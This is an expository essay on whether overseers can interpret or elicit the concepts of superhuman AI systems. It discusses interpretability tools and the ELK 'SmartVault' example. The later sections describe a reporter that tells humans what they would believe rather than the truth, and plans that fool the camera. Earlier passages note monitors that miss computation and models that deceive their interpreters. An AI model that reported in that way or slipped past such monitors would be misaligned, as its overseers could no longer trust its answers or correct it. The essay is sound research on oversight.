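# Assumptions about concepts humans lack, and why present AI models cannot test them

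## What it means for an AI system to have a concept that people lack

Much of AI safety research is about how people can supervise a system that may come to know more than they do. The overseer is the person or group who must judge whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. An overseer can watch what the system does, ask it questions or examine its inner workings. All of these get harder if the system sorts things into categories that people do not use.

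A concept is a distinction that a person or model represents and uses to predict, reason or act. Edible versus poisonous is one, and checkmate is another. An ontology is the whole set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. The informal essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives examples of ontologies: an agent might think in terms of atoms and the void, of classical physics, or of tables, chairs and people, and it may use several of these side by side, as humans do.

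Many plans for supervising AI systems more capable than any human assume either that people will be able to understand the system's concepts, or that what the system knows can still be translated into true answers to human questions, however strange its concepts are. Present language models arguably cannot test either assumption, because they learned most of their concepts from human writing.

### How a language model gets its concepts

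A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Nobody tells the network what a verb or a bribe is, but it learns such distinctions because they help it predict the next token. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that human categories are prominent in the training text, so we should expect a large overlap between the model's concepts and ours. Later training on human instructions and preferences also pushes the model's concepts toward ours, but the overlap need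 not be complete.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a checkable result, such as a won game or a correct proof. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. The reward does not depend on whether the output resembles human text. Developers can add outcome training to a pretrained language model, and some have used it to train game-playing programs without any human examples.

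As the network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called internal activations. At any one point in the computation, the activations form a vector, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), and these vectors contain the information the network has computed about its input. Researchers can read every number exactly, but none of them is labeled.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from those activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher collects sentences already marked true or false, records the activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about falsehood, or about something that happened to correlate with falsehood in the researcher's examples. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems,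 documents the second possibility as a known weakness. A more important limit here is that this kind of probe needs labeled examples, which people cannot provide for a concept they lack.

Even a successful probe does not show that the model has the concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria for when activations represent a property, such as "something is covering the lens" in a network that predicts video. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a successful probe indicates. Second, the network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the predictions worse. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so researchers should be able to make the network treat a clear lens as covered by copying in activations from a covered-lens case.

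### One camera, three kinds of ignorance

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a room people can see only through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show. A thief may have put a screen in front of the lens.

Suppose the owners ask whether the camera shows the real room. They understand the question and would recognise the answer, so they have the concepts they need and lack only a fact. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish two ways in which one party can know more than another in such cases. It may have better observations, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he turned a telescope on Neptune, a planet whose position other astronomers had only inferred. Or it may draw better conclusions from the same observations. A drone and its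 operator can both receive the drone's laser range readings, a cloud of points that means nothing to the operator. The drone will have a much better idea of how far away the wall is, though the operator understands the question equally well.

An unfamiliar concept is one that people do not have now but could learn. Suppose, as an invented example, that the guarding system predicts so well partly because it tracks a relation between the vibration of the floor, the load on the power supply and the delay of the door lock. This pattern appears a few minutes before any screen goes up, and no engineer has ever noticed it. No word exists for it, but somebody could compare fifty cases and coin one, and the guards would be using it within a week. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for new words of this kind, for machine concepts that people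 need to learn, and also for new words that teach human concepts to machines. In a real case described in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, researchers isolated concepts in a chess program that do not appear in human games. Expert players could understand these concepts, though they struggled where one conflicted heavily with accepted ideas of good play.

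Finally, suppose the system sorts the states of the building by a distinction that depends on thousands of quantities at once, with exceptions to the exceptions, so that any accurate description of it would be about as long as the computation itself. Engineers might locate the distinction, measure when it is active, and see the predictions fail when they delete it, but they still could not say what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues stress this difference between identifying a representation and interpreting it. An untranslatable concept is one that no feasible explanation would convey to people. Some papers call it an alien concept.

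The word "feasible" is important there. A physical network stores its numbers at finite precision, so it has a finite number N of possible internal states, and there are 2^N ways to divide those states into ones that have a property and ones that lack it. As Pierucci and colleagues note, one could in principle describe any such division by listing its members. The list would be hopelessly long. A concept in a real network is therefore untranslatable only relative to the time, tools and teaching skill available, all of which can increase. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and cannot explain how any of it works. The physicist's concepts may as well be untranslatable for that audience, although students now learn them in a few years. The border between unfamiliar and untranslatable concepts is therefore blurred,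 and an overseer who has failed to understand a concept cannot easily tell which kind it is.

The distinction between lacking an answer and lacking a concept is clearer, and research on one does not automatically apply to the other. Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume in their proofs that the developers and the AI agent describe the world with the same variables, and they say this sets aside the problem of mismatched ontologies.

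### Two notations for the gap

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H for the set that its human interpreter understands. If C_M is contained in C_H, the interpreter can follow everything the machine uses. The set C_M ∖ C_H contains the machine's concepts that the interpreter lacks. Some of these become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, C_A, so C_A ⊂ (C_M ∖ C_H). In the vault example, the idea of a covered lens belongs to both C_M and C_H. The pattern in floor, power and lock belongs to C_M ∖ C_H but not to C_A, and the thousand-quantity distinction belongs to C_A.

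The notation in *Xeno-Interpretability* looks much the same and cuts in a different place. There M is the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and X is the rest:

X = M ∖ H.

H is a subset of the model's own representations, so unlike C_H, it contains no human concepts that the model lacks. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, H is roughly C_M ∩ C_H, so X corresponds to all of C_M ∖ C_H. X is therefore broader than C_A, because it includes concepts that are not available to people today but that they could learn next month.

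Pierucci and colleagues' own examples support this. Their first hypothetical member of X is the "Echoid", an internal pattern that makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They write that this regularity is arbitrary but that people could describe it completely, so nothing of that kind can be in C_A. Elsewhere they seem to make a stronger claim, as when they contrast their subject with cases that require no concept "that humans are themselves incapable of representing", so a reader has to check which claim they are making. If researchers one day exhibit a member of X, they will have shown that the model has a concept we lack, but not that we could never learn it.

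### The two assumptions

The interpretability assumption is that overseers can understand the concepts that matter to a superhuman system's behaviour. In set terms, C_A contains none of the members of C_M that affect anything the overseer has to judge, or so few that missing them does no harm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a version of this as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism: given sufficient time, good explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools, humans can understand all (in the strong form) or most (in the weak form) of what is important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class. They don't define the suitable class or argue that the principle is true. They claim only that if even the weak form is false, the field of mechanistic interpretability cannot achieve its aim of explaining neural networks by uncovering their internal mechanisms.

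Any plan to audit a system by reverse-engineering those mechanisms therefore needs the assumption. So does any plan to monitor the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes how the written reasoning may replace the concept the model used with the closest human one, and so no longer be a faithful record. Safety evaluations also depend on the assumption, though less obviously. Evaluators test for deception, power seeking or sycophancy because, as Pierucci and colleagues observe, people can specify these categories in advance. A clean result is reassuring only if the categories tested cover everything important to the system's behaviour.

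The elicitation assumption is that overseers can still obtain what a system knows, as true answers to human questions, when its ontology differs from theirs. First, for each human concept the overseer asks about, there must be a function that maps the model's internal variables to the value of that concept. Second, developers must be able to train a component that computes this function, rather than one whose answers merely sound right. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes learning this map, from an AI's model of the world to a human's, as the core difficulty.

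Christiano and colleagues explain the first part with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables whose arrows show what depends on what, with probabilities attached. They expect each variable in the human's net to correspond to a function of variables in the AI's. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's net might instead have a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short procedure can then compute the human's variable from the AI's by going through the points, finding the diamond, and checking which human description covers its coordinates.

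A stricter version appears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Let λ̂(s) list how strongly each feature of the model's ontology is present in a course of events s, and let λ(s) do the same for the human ontology. An ontology translation is then a linear map Ψ with

Ψ(λ̂(s)) = λ(s)

for every s. Linearity is an extra demand, since Christiano and colleagues would accept more complicated functions. But no function of any kind will do if two courses of events look identical in the model's ontology and differ in the human one. Where a model lumps together what people tell apart, a translator can at best report odds.

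The question-answering component that Christiano and colleagues hope to train needs this assumption. So do some forms of amplified oversight, which give human evaluators AI help so that their feedback is accurate. In the version that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* sketches, the help is access to Ψ itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also needs the assumption. It exposes a model to many grades of oversight and is meant to draw out, at deployment, what the model has learned about how an ideal evaluator would judge. Probes need the assumption too, because a monitor that classifies a model's activations as "deceptive" or "honest" is computing a human concept from the model's variables.

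The interpretability assumption is that the model's concepts can be expressed in ours, while the elicitation assumption is that ours can be computed from the model's. Neither implies the other. A system that represents the world as coordinates and fields might reach its decisions through distinctions that nobody will ever understand, yet the diamond's location would still be easy to calculate from its variables. Conversely, a crude predictor might use only two concepts that a child understands, "the picture is steady" and "the lights are on", and nobody could work out from them whether the diamond has gone.

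Elicitation may be less vulnerable to alien concepts than direct inspection, because it requires much less understanding of the system. The owners of the diamond don't need to know how the thief fooled the camera if they can get a truthful "no" to one plain question. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that alien concepts will defeat direct inspection of a system but suggests they might matter less for methods that elicit answers. This is one writer's hunch, and it assumes that the human question has an answer somewhere in the machine's ontology. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world, and they leave the question open.

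## The assumption that overseers can interpret a superhuman system's concepts

Interpretability methods turn activations, which are unlabeled numbers, into something an overseer can read, and each method uses human concepts at some step. Probes, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens use them at different steps, so each would fail in a different way on a concept that no human has, and the overseer would not get an error message from any of them.

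### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe relies on a human concept from the start, because researchers use that concept to label the probe's training examples. If the network's behaviour depends on a distinction that no human has, no one will build a probe for it, and there will be no output to examine. A probe for a similar human concept may still score well, because the two distinctions agree on the researcher's examples, and then fail on untested inputs. Pierucci and colleagues list other techniques that also depend on human concepts. To find a "persona vector", for instance, researchers start with a plain-language description of a personality trait and use it to build contrasting cases.

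Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector z as a sum of a few directions taken from a long learned dictionary:

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here b is a constant offset, the dᵢ are the directions, and each fᵢ (zero or positive) is the strength of direction dᵢ in this vector. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it will correspond to a single concept.

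This process identifies each feature only by a number, such as 21,407. A researcher or a language model then gathers the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Human concepts enter at this naming stage, but human theory enters earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that concepts are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Two popular designs add the assumption that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. A concept that doesn't fit these assumptions might never become a feature. Presumably it would be spread over many features or left in the part of the vector that the sum fails to reproduce.

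If a concept humans lack did become a feature, it would most likely get a plausible label that is slightly wrong. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a single feature that fires on a false promise in conversation, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as the listener expects, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a branch near the end of a program that changes its output. A labeler would write "violated expectation" and look no further. The model might be using a more exact concept, for which that phrase is only the nearest approximation. To find out, somebody would have to use the label to predict when the feature fires on new inputs, and then notice a pattern in the wrong predictions.

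A list of well-labeled features can describe a model's input better than it describes the model itself. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on formal languages, where autoencoder features correlated with interpretable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the network's computation.

### Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

A natural language autoencoder uses prose instead of the dictionary. One component describes an activation vector in writing, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description preserved. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that free-text methods of this kind can express relations and many-word concepts, but require a lot of computation,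 with some risk that the descriptions have no basis in the activations.

Human concepts enter through the text in the middle. If the model used a concept nobody has, the description might be fluent but incomplete, and the rebuilt vector would then be off. That error would be a useful warning, because it measures what the description left out. But the rebuilt vector might also be accurate even though the second component interprets the words differently than a person would. The reconstruction score alone cannot rule this out, because it is computed without a human reader.

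The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduce and test mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, returns single words. At every layer, a language model holds a vector h for each token position, and later layers read this vector and add to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens rests on a question about small changes: if researchers nudged the vector at layer ℓ, how would the final vectors change, at this position and at later ones? The matrix of derivatives that answers this is a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

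J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

They then apply it to whatever activation they want to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Sorting the scores gives a short list of words that this activation would make the model more likely to produce, on average across contexts. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, and the J-space is the set of all vectors that a few of these directions (usually at most 25) can add up to.

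The lists reflect representations that affect what the model says. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". In a stricter test, they split the model's full vector for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping along the J-space part put the substituted concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping along the rest.

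The audits are the most encouraging part for an overseer. Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model's visible output contained nothing of the kind, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model trained to write malicious code. This is good evidence that some safety-relevant reasoning in present models uses concepts people share. But these models learned from human text, so the audits provide little evidence about a system that didn't.

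The lens relies on human concepts because it has one direction per token in the vocabulary and can return only tokens. Even "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that the reader has to join. A concept with no word would presumably appear as the nearest familiar words, or as a list of tokens with no apparent connection. Gurnee and colleagues do find lists they can't interpret. They don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise, and they have not studied the cases systematically. An overseer using the lens on an untranslatable concept would therefore see output that researchers already see occasionally and can't explain.

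Much of the computation also bypasses the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. This computation can still use ordinary human concepts, such as a character count. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track how many characters are in the current line, yet number words don't appear in the lens and swapping the number directions doesn't move the line break. The count is in a form the lens doesn't pick up. When the researchers asked Claude for the count directly, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, since a misaligned behaviour that training had made routine might run outside it.

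### Familiar results from familiar instruments

Interpretability researchers have found representations of refusal, sentiment, truth, grammatical number, places, dates and personality traits. People already had words for almost everything these researchers have found. Pierucci and colleagues find this surprising because a network could organise its activations in so many ways. They call it a Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any extraterrestrials.

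They answer that the search favors familiar concepts. When researchers choose a human concept and test whether the model has it, they can only find concepts from their own list. Methods that start without a list, such as sparse autoencoders, still have some of the same bias, because researchers usually judge the resulting features by whether they can be given coherent human-readable labels. The absence of unfamiliar concepts from published findings is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks them.

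This is a sound objection to concluding that there are only human concepts because we have found only human concepts, but it is not evidence that there are others. Language models learn from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect the overlap to be large, so even a neutral search might find mostly familiar concepts. A census could help show whether the findings so far reflect a biased search or the models themselves. Researchers would draw features at random, keep those that demonstrably affect the model's output, and report how often a label predicts a feature's behaviour on new inputs, counting the features they cannot label rather than dropping them. They could start with the lens readings that nobody can interpret. Pierucci and colleagues propose a similar search but have not carried it out, and the examples in their catalogue are hypothetical.

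### What the cardinality argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Let Z be the set of internal states a network can be in at a given point in its computation. A property is any subset of Z, and a state has the property if it is in the subset. For example, the states whose activation along the refusal direction exceeds a threshold t define a property, and so does an arbitrary set of states with nothing in common.

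A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. All such strings can be listed, shortest first, so the describable properties can be listed too, as D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Z is usually idealised as infinite when activations are real numbers, so we can pick distinct states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on from it. Let Q be the property that zₙ has exactly when it does not have Dₙ. Q differs from each Dₙ at zₙ, so Q is not on the list. The rule defining Q doesn't count as one of the descriptions, because it refers to the whole list and to what every entry means. The same reasoning is behind Cantor's theorem, which Pierucci and colleagues cite and which implies that an infinite set has too many properties to list.

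In a physical network Z is finite, so every property can be described, but most have no short description. A toy network with only 1,000 possible states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties, while there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so descriptions that short cover less than one property in 2⁸⁹⁹.

The argument does not depend on training, so it applies equally to a pendulum, whose angle can take infinitely many values. A pendulum also has undescribable properties, though no one thinks it has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most undescribable properties are arbitrary divisions of the state space, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people cannot express.

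The infinite version can be pushed aside altogether, I think fairly, on grounds they don't raise.

A trained network's weights form a finite file, so anyone can specify a distinction the network computes by giving the weights, the readout and the threshold. Every distinction a real network uses is therefore describable in the argument's sense, and no real network could use the indescribable properties that Cantor's theorem guarantees. An overseer should worry about a description that exists but conveys nothing. The finite version of the argument comes closer to this concern because it is about the length of descriptions, but it counts arbitrary subsets, while training favours distinctions that help with prediction across many inputs.

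### Locating a representation without knowing what it means

The more useful part of *Xeno-Interpretability* is its account of how researchers could study a representation they cannot interpret. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, which means specifying the internal structure under study, from interpretation, which means stating in human terms what distinction that structure encodes. Researchers can designate a structure by giving either its coordinates or a repeatable procedure for finding it.

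Researchers can then test whether the structure matters. Call its value Z_ξ and let Y be something measurable that happens later, such as a refusal or the choice of a tool. The test is whether

P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z))

where "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Pierucci and colleagues ask for comparison with random directions, because pushing a network's activations in almost any direction can disturb its output. They also want the final test run on data that played no part in the search. A candidate for a concept without a human counterpart has to turn up reliably, affect the computation, and attract only weak or unstable labels while the structure itself stays put.

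The requirement about labels is the awkward one because labels may fail for different reasons. The concept may be beyond people, or the labeler may have been tired, used too few examples or lacked the right specialist knowledge. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

An overseer could still use a structure that they can locate inside a system but can't interpret. They could log when it is active, delete it, and compare what the system does with and without it. If its activity reliably preceded sabotage, that would be reason enough to shut the system down. But somebody has to recognise the sabotage first. With a superhuman system whose plans people can't evaluate, the overseer could detect the structure's activity but couldn't tell whether it indicated harm.

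### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is in effect the conjecture that people can go from locating a system's concepts to understanding them, either for all the concepts that matter to its behaviour (the strong form) or for most of them (the weak form). Neither form has been proven. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the truth of the weak form "load-bearing" for the field, and say that if someone refuted it, researchers should consider working on something else.

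The principle is modeled on an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds are universal explainers in the same way, able to understand any mind of their class. The analogy gives the principle little support as it stands. A person could in principle work through a network's multiplications by hand, for longer than anyone lives, and still understand nothing about the network. Being able to simulate a system is therefore not enough to understand it, and nobody has yet said what the equivalent of universal simulation would be for explanation.

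Another part of their paper contains what looks like a better reason for hope, though they don't present it as one. Networks generalise to new cases by exploiting regularities in the world, the same ones scientists rely on, and any regularity allows a shorter description of the data. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge when discussing what an explanation is, a zip file is also a shorter description and does not obviously give more understanding than the original. The description has to be short in a form people can use, and they hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter already has.

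The weak form may not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to the share of variance explained. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance almost entirely determined what the model reported. An explanation that left out that part would have covered about 93 percent of the variance but missed what an overseer most wanted to know.

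### Whether people can learn the missing concepts

People can learn new concepts. Physicists learned to think in terms of entropy, and chess grandmasters have practised with concepts extracted from a chess program. If overseers can keep learning, the concepts they lack today matter less than how fast they can learn them.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested one way of naming a model's concepts. They added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model, while keeping every other weight frozen. The training examples were questions that ended by asking for the kind of answer the new word names, paired with answers that showed the concept and with ordinary answers that didn't. Anything the model learned about the concept in training therefore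 had to be stored in the new embedding.

They trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On 100 held-out questions, they measured how far each word moved the model from its default behaviour toward the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap, but the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

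Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new word meant. It produced definitions, although its training had included none. They checked these with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with its definition and tests whether the behaviour persists. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the answers to twelve questions, closed 83 percent of the gap on average. The first synonym the model offered closed 25 percent, and the best one 39 percent. Some long descriptions did much worse than average. For the "like" concept, the long description closed only 32 percent of the gap, while the new word closed 103 percent.

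Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, but a description can work on a model without making sense to a person. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its single-sentence word. Hewitt and colleagues took this for a mistake, but when they tried asking Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different and larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who read "lack" in a report would not have known that it meant brevity. Natural language autoencoders carry the same risk, because text can pass information from one model component to another without informing the human who reads it.

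Longer descriptions can mislead in ways that are harder to notice. The one for wrong answers closed 127 percent of the gap, more than the trained word did. It included instructions to be confused or unhelpful, to answer with a random word or string of characters, and to leave sentences unfinished. Following them produces wrong answers, but a person who learned the concept from this text would think it meant something closer to "gibberish" than to "incorrect".

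People could state all seven concepts beforehand, so the researchers could score them. The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", meaning an answer to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers in 67 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead. The model could therefore learn the concept from data, but the experiment did not test whether a person could. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, Hewitt writes that nobody has yet characterised the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned.

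In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for agentic interpretability, in which a person learns about a model by talking with it over many turns. The model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and adjusts its explanations to fit. They imagine a chess program that works out which kinds of position a player finds hard, introduces one new concept and sets puzzles on it.

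Kim and colleagues also propose a test of understanding that involves people. They treat the machine's concept as a function f that assigns a value c = f(x, y) to an input x and an output y. After the conversation, the learner predicts c for new cases, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Where researchers can't compute f directly, they would measure improvement on a task, such as a rise in a chess player's rating. For an overseer's purposes, this is a much better test than plug-in evaluation, but it wouldn't establish that the learner can judge whether a system acting on the concept is behaving acceptably. Kim and colleagues report no results because theirs is a position paper with hypothetical examples. They expect human trials to be costly and hard to repeat, and suggest using language models as stand-ins for the learners during development, which would reintroduce machine-only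 synonyms.

The method also needs a model that behaves as if it wants to teach. Kim and colleagues say the method may not suit a model that deceives successfully, and that inspecting the network's internals may work better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering the model's internal mechanisms during the conversation and asking it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the evidence. But to catch an inconsistency, researchers would need to understand the mechanism they had altered.

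## The assumption that a system's knowledge can still be elicited

An overseer who can't follow a system's concepts may still hope to get true answers from it. In their 2021 report on the diamond and the camera, Christiano and colleagues gave the most detailed account of how this could work and how it could fail. They call the problem eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world but does not necessarily report.

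### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. Its owners can't work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they give that job to an AI system. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, people (or a model trained on their judgments) score the predicted footage, and the SmartVault carries out the sequence with the best score.

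This works even if nobody understands the actions. But some sequences lead to reassuring footage because they swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the lens. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough planner may get around any given set, and the owners would have to keep adding cameras as their own security system found ways around them.

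Developers would rather ask the system. They reason that the predictor must represent the screen somehow, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. So they give the network a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer because a weak AI is in control and any tampering is obvious, and hope it keeps answering truthfully in cases where people can't tell what the right answer is.

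To see what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net. Given the early footage and the actions, the predictor computes probabilities for all its other variables, including the later footage. A human who watches both clips does the same with a different set of variables. Real networks are messier, but if a training method fails in this simple case, there is little reason to trust it in harder ones.

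The desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human's variables and answers from those. The feared alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the human's net, and reports what a person who watched the footage would conclude.

### Two reporters with the same score

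An invented example shows why training may not separate them. Let x be the diamond's position along a corridor, in metres. The vault runs from x = 0 to x = 10. Let s = 1 if a screen covers the camera lens, and e = 1 if the edge of the screen is visible in the image. Thieves put up screens only to hide a theft, and the question is always "Is the diamond in the vault?"

The direct translator answers "yes" exactly when 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. The human simulator has to reason from the footage with human beliefs. Suppose people start out 98 percent confident that the diamond is in the vault, with a 1.9 percent chance of an open theft and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft behind a screen. They think 95 percent of screens leave a visible edge, and that a trick of the light looks like an edge once in 100,000 times. When the footage shows a diamond and no edge, their probability of theft is

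(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000. When there is an edge, the same calculation gives 99 percent.

| Case | Training examples | x | s | e | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 900 | 4 | 0 | 0 | diamond | yes | yes |
| Open theft | 60 | 35 | 0 | 0 | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Clumsy screen | 40 | 35 | 1 | 1 | diamond, edge in shot | no | no |
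| Hidden screen | 0 | 35 | 1 | 0 | diamond | no | yes |

Both reporters get all 1,000 training questions right. They differ only on the hidden screen, which is missing from the training set because nobody could label it correctly.

Adding human-labelled clips with hidden screens would make things worse. People would label 40 such clips "yes", so the human simulator would score 1,040 out of 1,040 and the direct translator 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the problem is hard enough without them.

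The simulator's mistakes also wouldn't stay rare in use. Suppose that bolting the doors keeps the diamond safe in 95 percent of predicted futures, while a flawless screen gets a "yes" from the human simulator in 99.9 percent. The search picks the screen because it gets a "yes" more often. If the search covers several million plans, a reporter that is wrong about one plan in a million can still be wrong about the plan the search picks.

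### Labels from better-informed people

The obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the footage. Christiano and colleagues consider several versions of this remedy, and for each one they look for any case, however contrived, in which it would fail.

A trusted person could operate the actuators, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observers check a few others and find nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observers would lose points, but one that searches the human net thoroughly enough to check all 100 would not. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

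AI assistants might teach people the physics, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less effort than science does. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more compute to train. In that case, the reporter could simulate the best-informed human that the available compute allows, and be wrong wherever the predictor knows more than that human.

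Finally, people could adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, even if no scientist would have arrived at it. The problem of missing concepts arises here because the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well but have no way to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe. Deriving the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to everyday objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But they want a procedure that would let people recognise the right match for any net, and they don't have one.

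### Ontology identification

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) calls this problem ontology identification. It assumes that the learned model makes its predictions by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the task is to find the correspondence. The other main difficulty it describes is a predictor that runs learning processes or goal-directed searches of its own. The paper leaves open whether ontology identification was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining problem.

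The easiest mismatches to picture are differences in level of abstraction. A system might represent the world as atoms where people think in solid objects, or forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any one person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches in which the model's variables hardly look like abstractions at all and are neither finer nor coarser than ours. They also think it plausible that models mostly use familiar concepts that researchers haven't found yet.

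The whole approach depends on the assumption that each variable in the human net is some function of the predictor's variables. For example, "inside the vault" is a function of the diamond's coordinates, given in the table above as the test 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes in a footnote that it has no precise account of what these functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". It offers the intuition that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human's variables.

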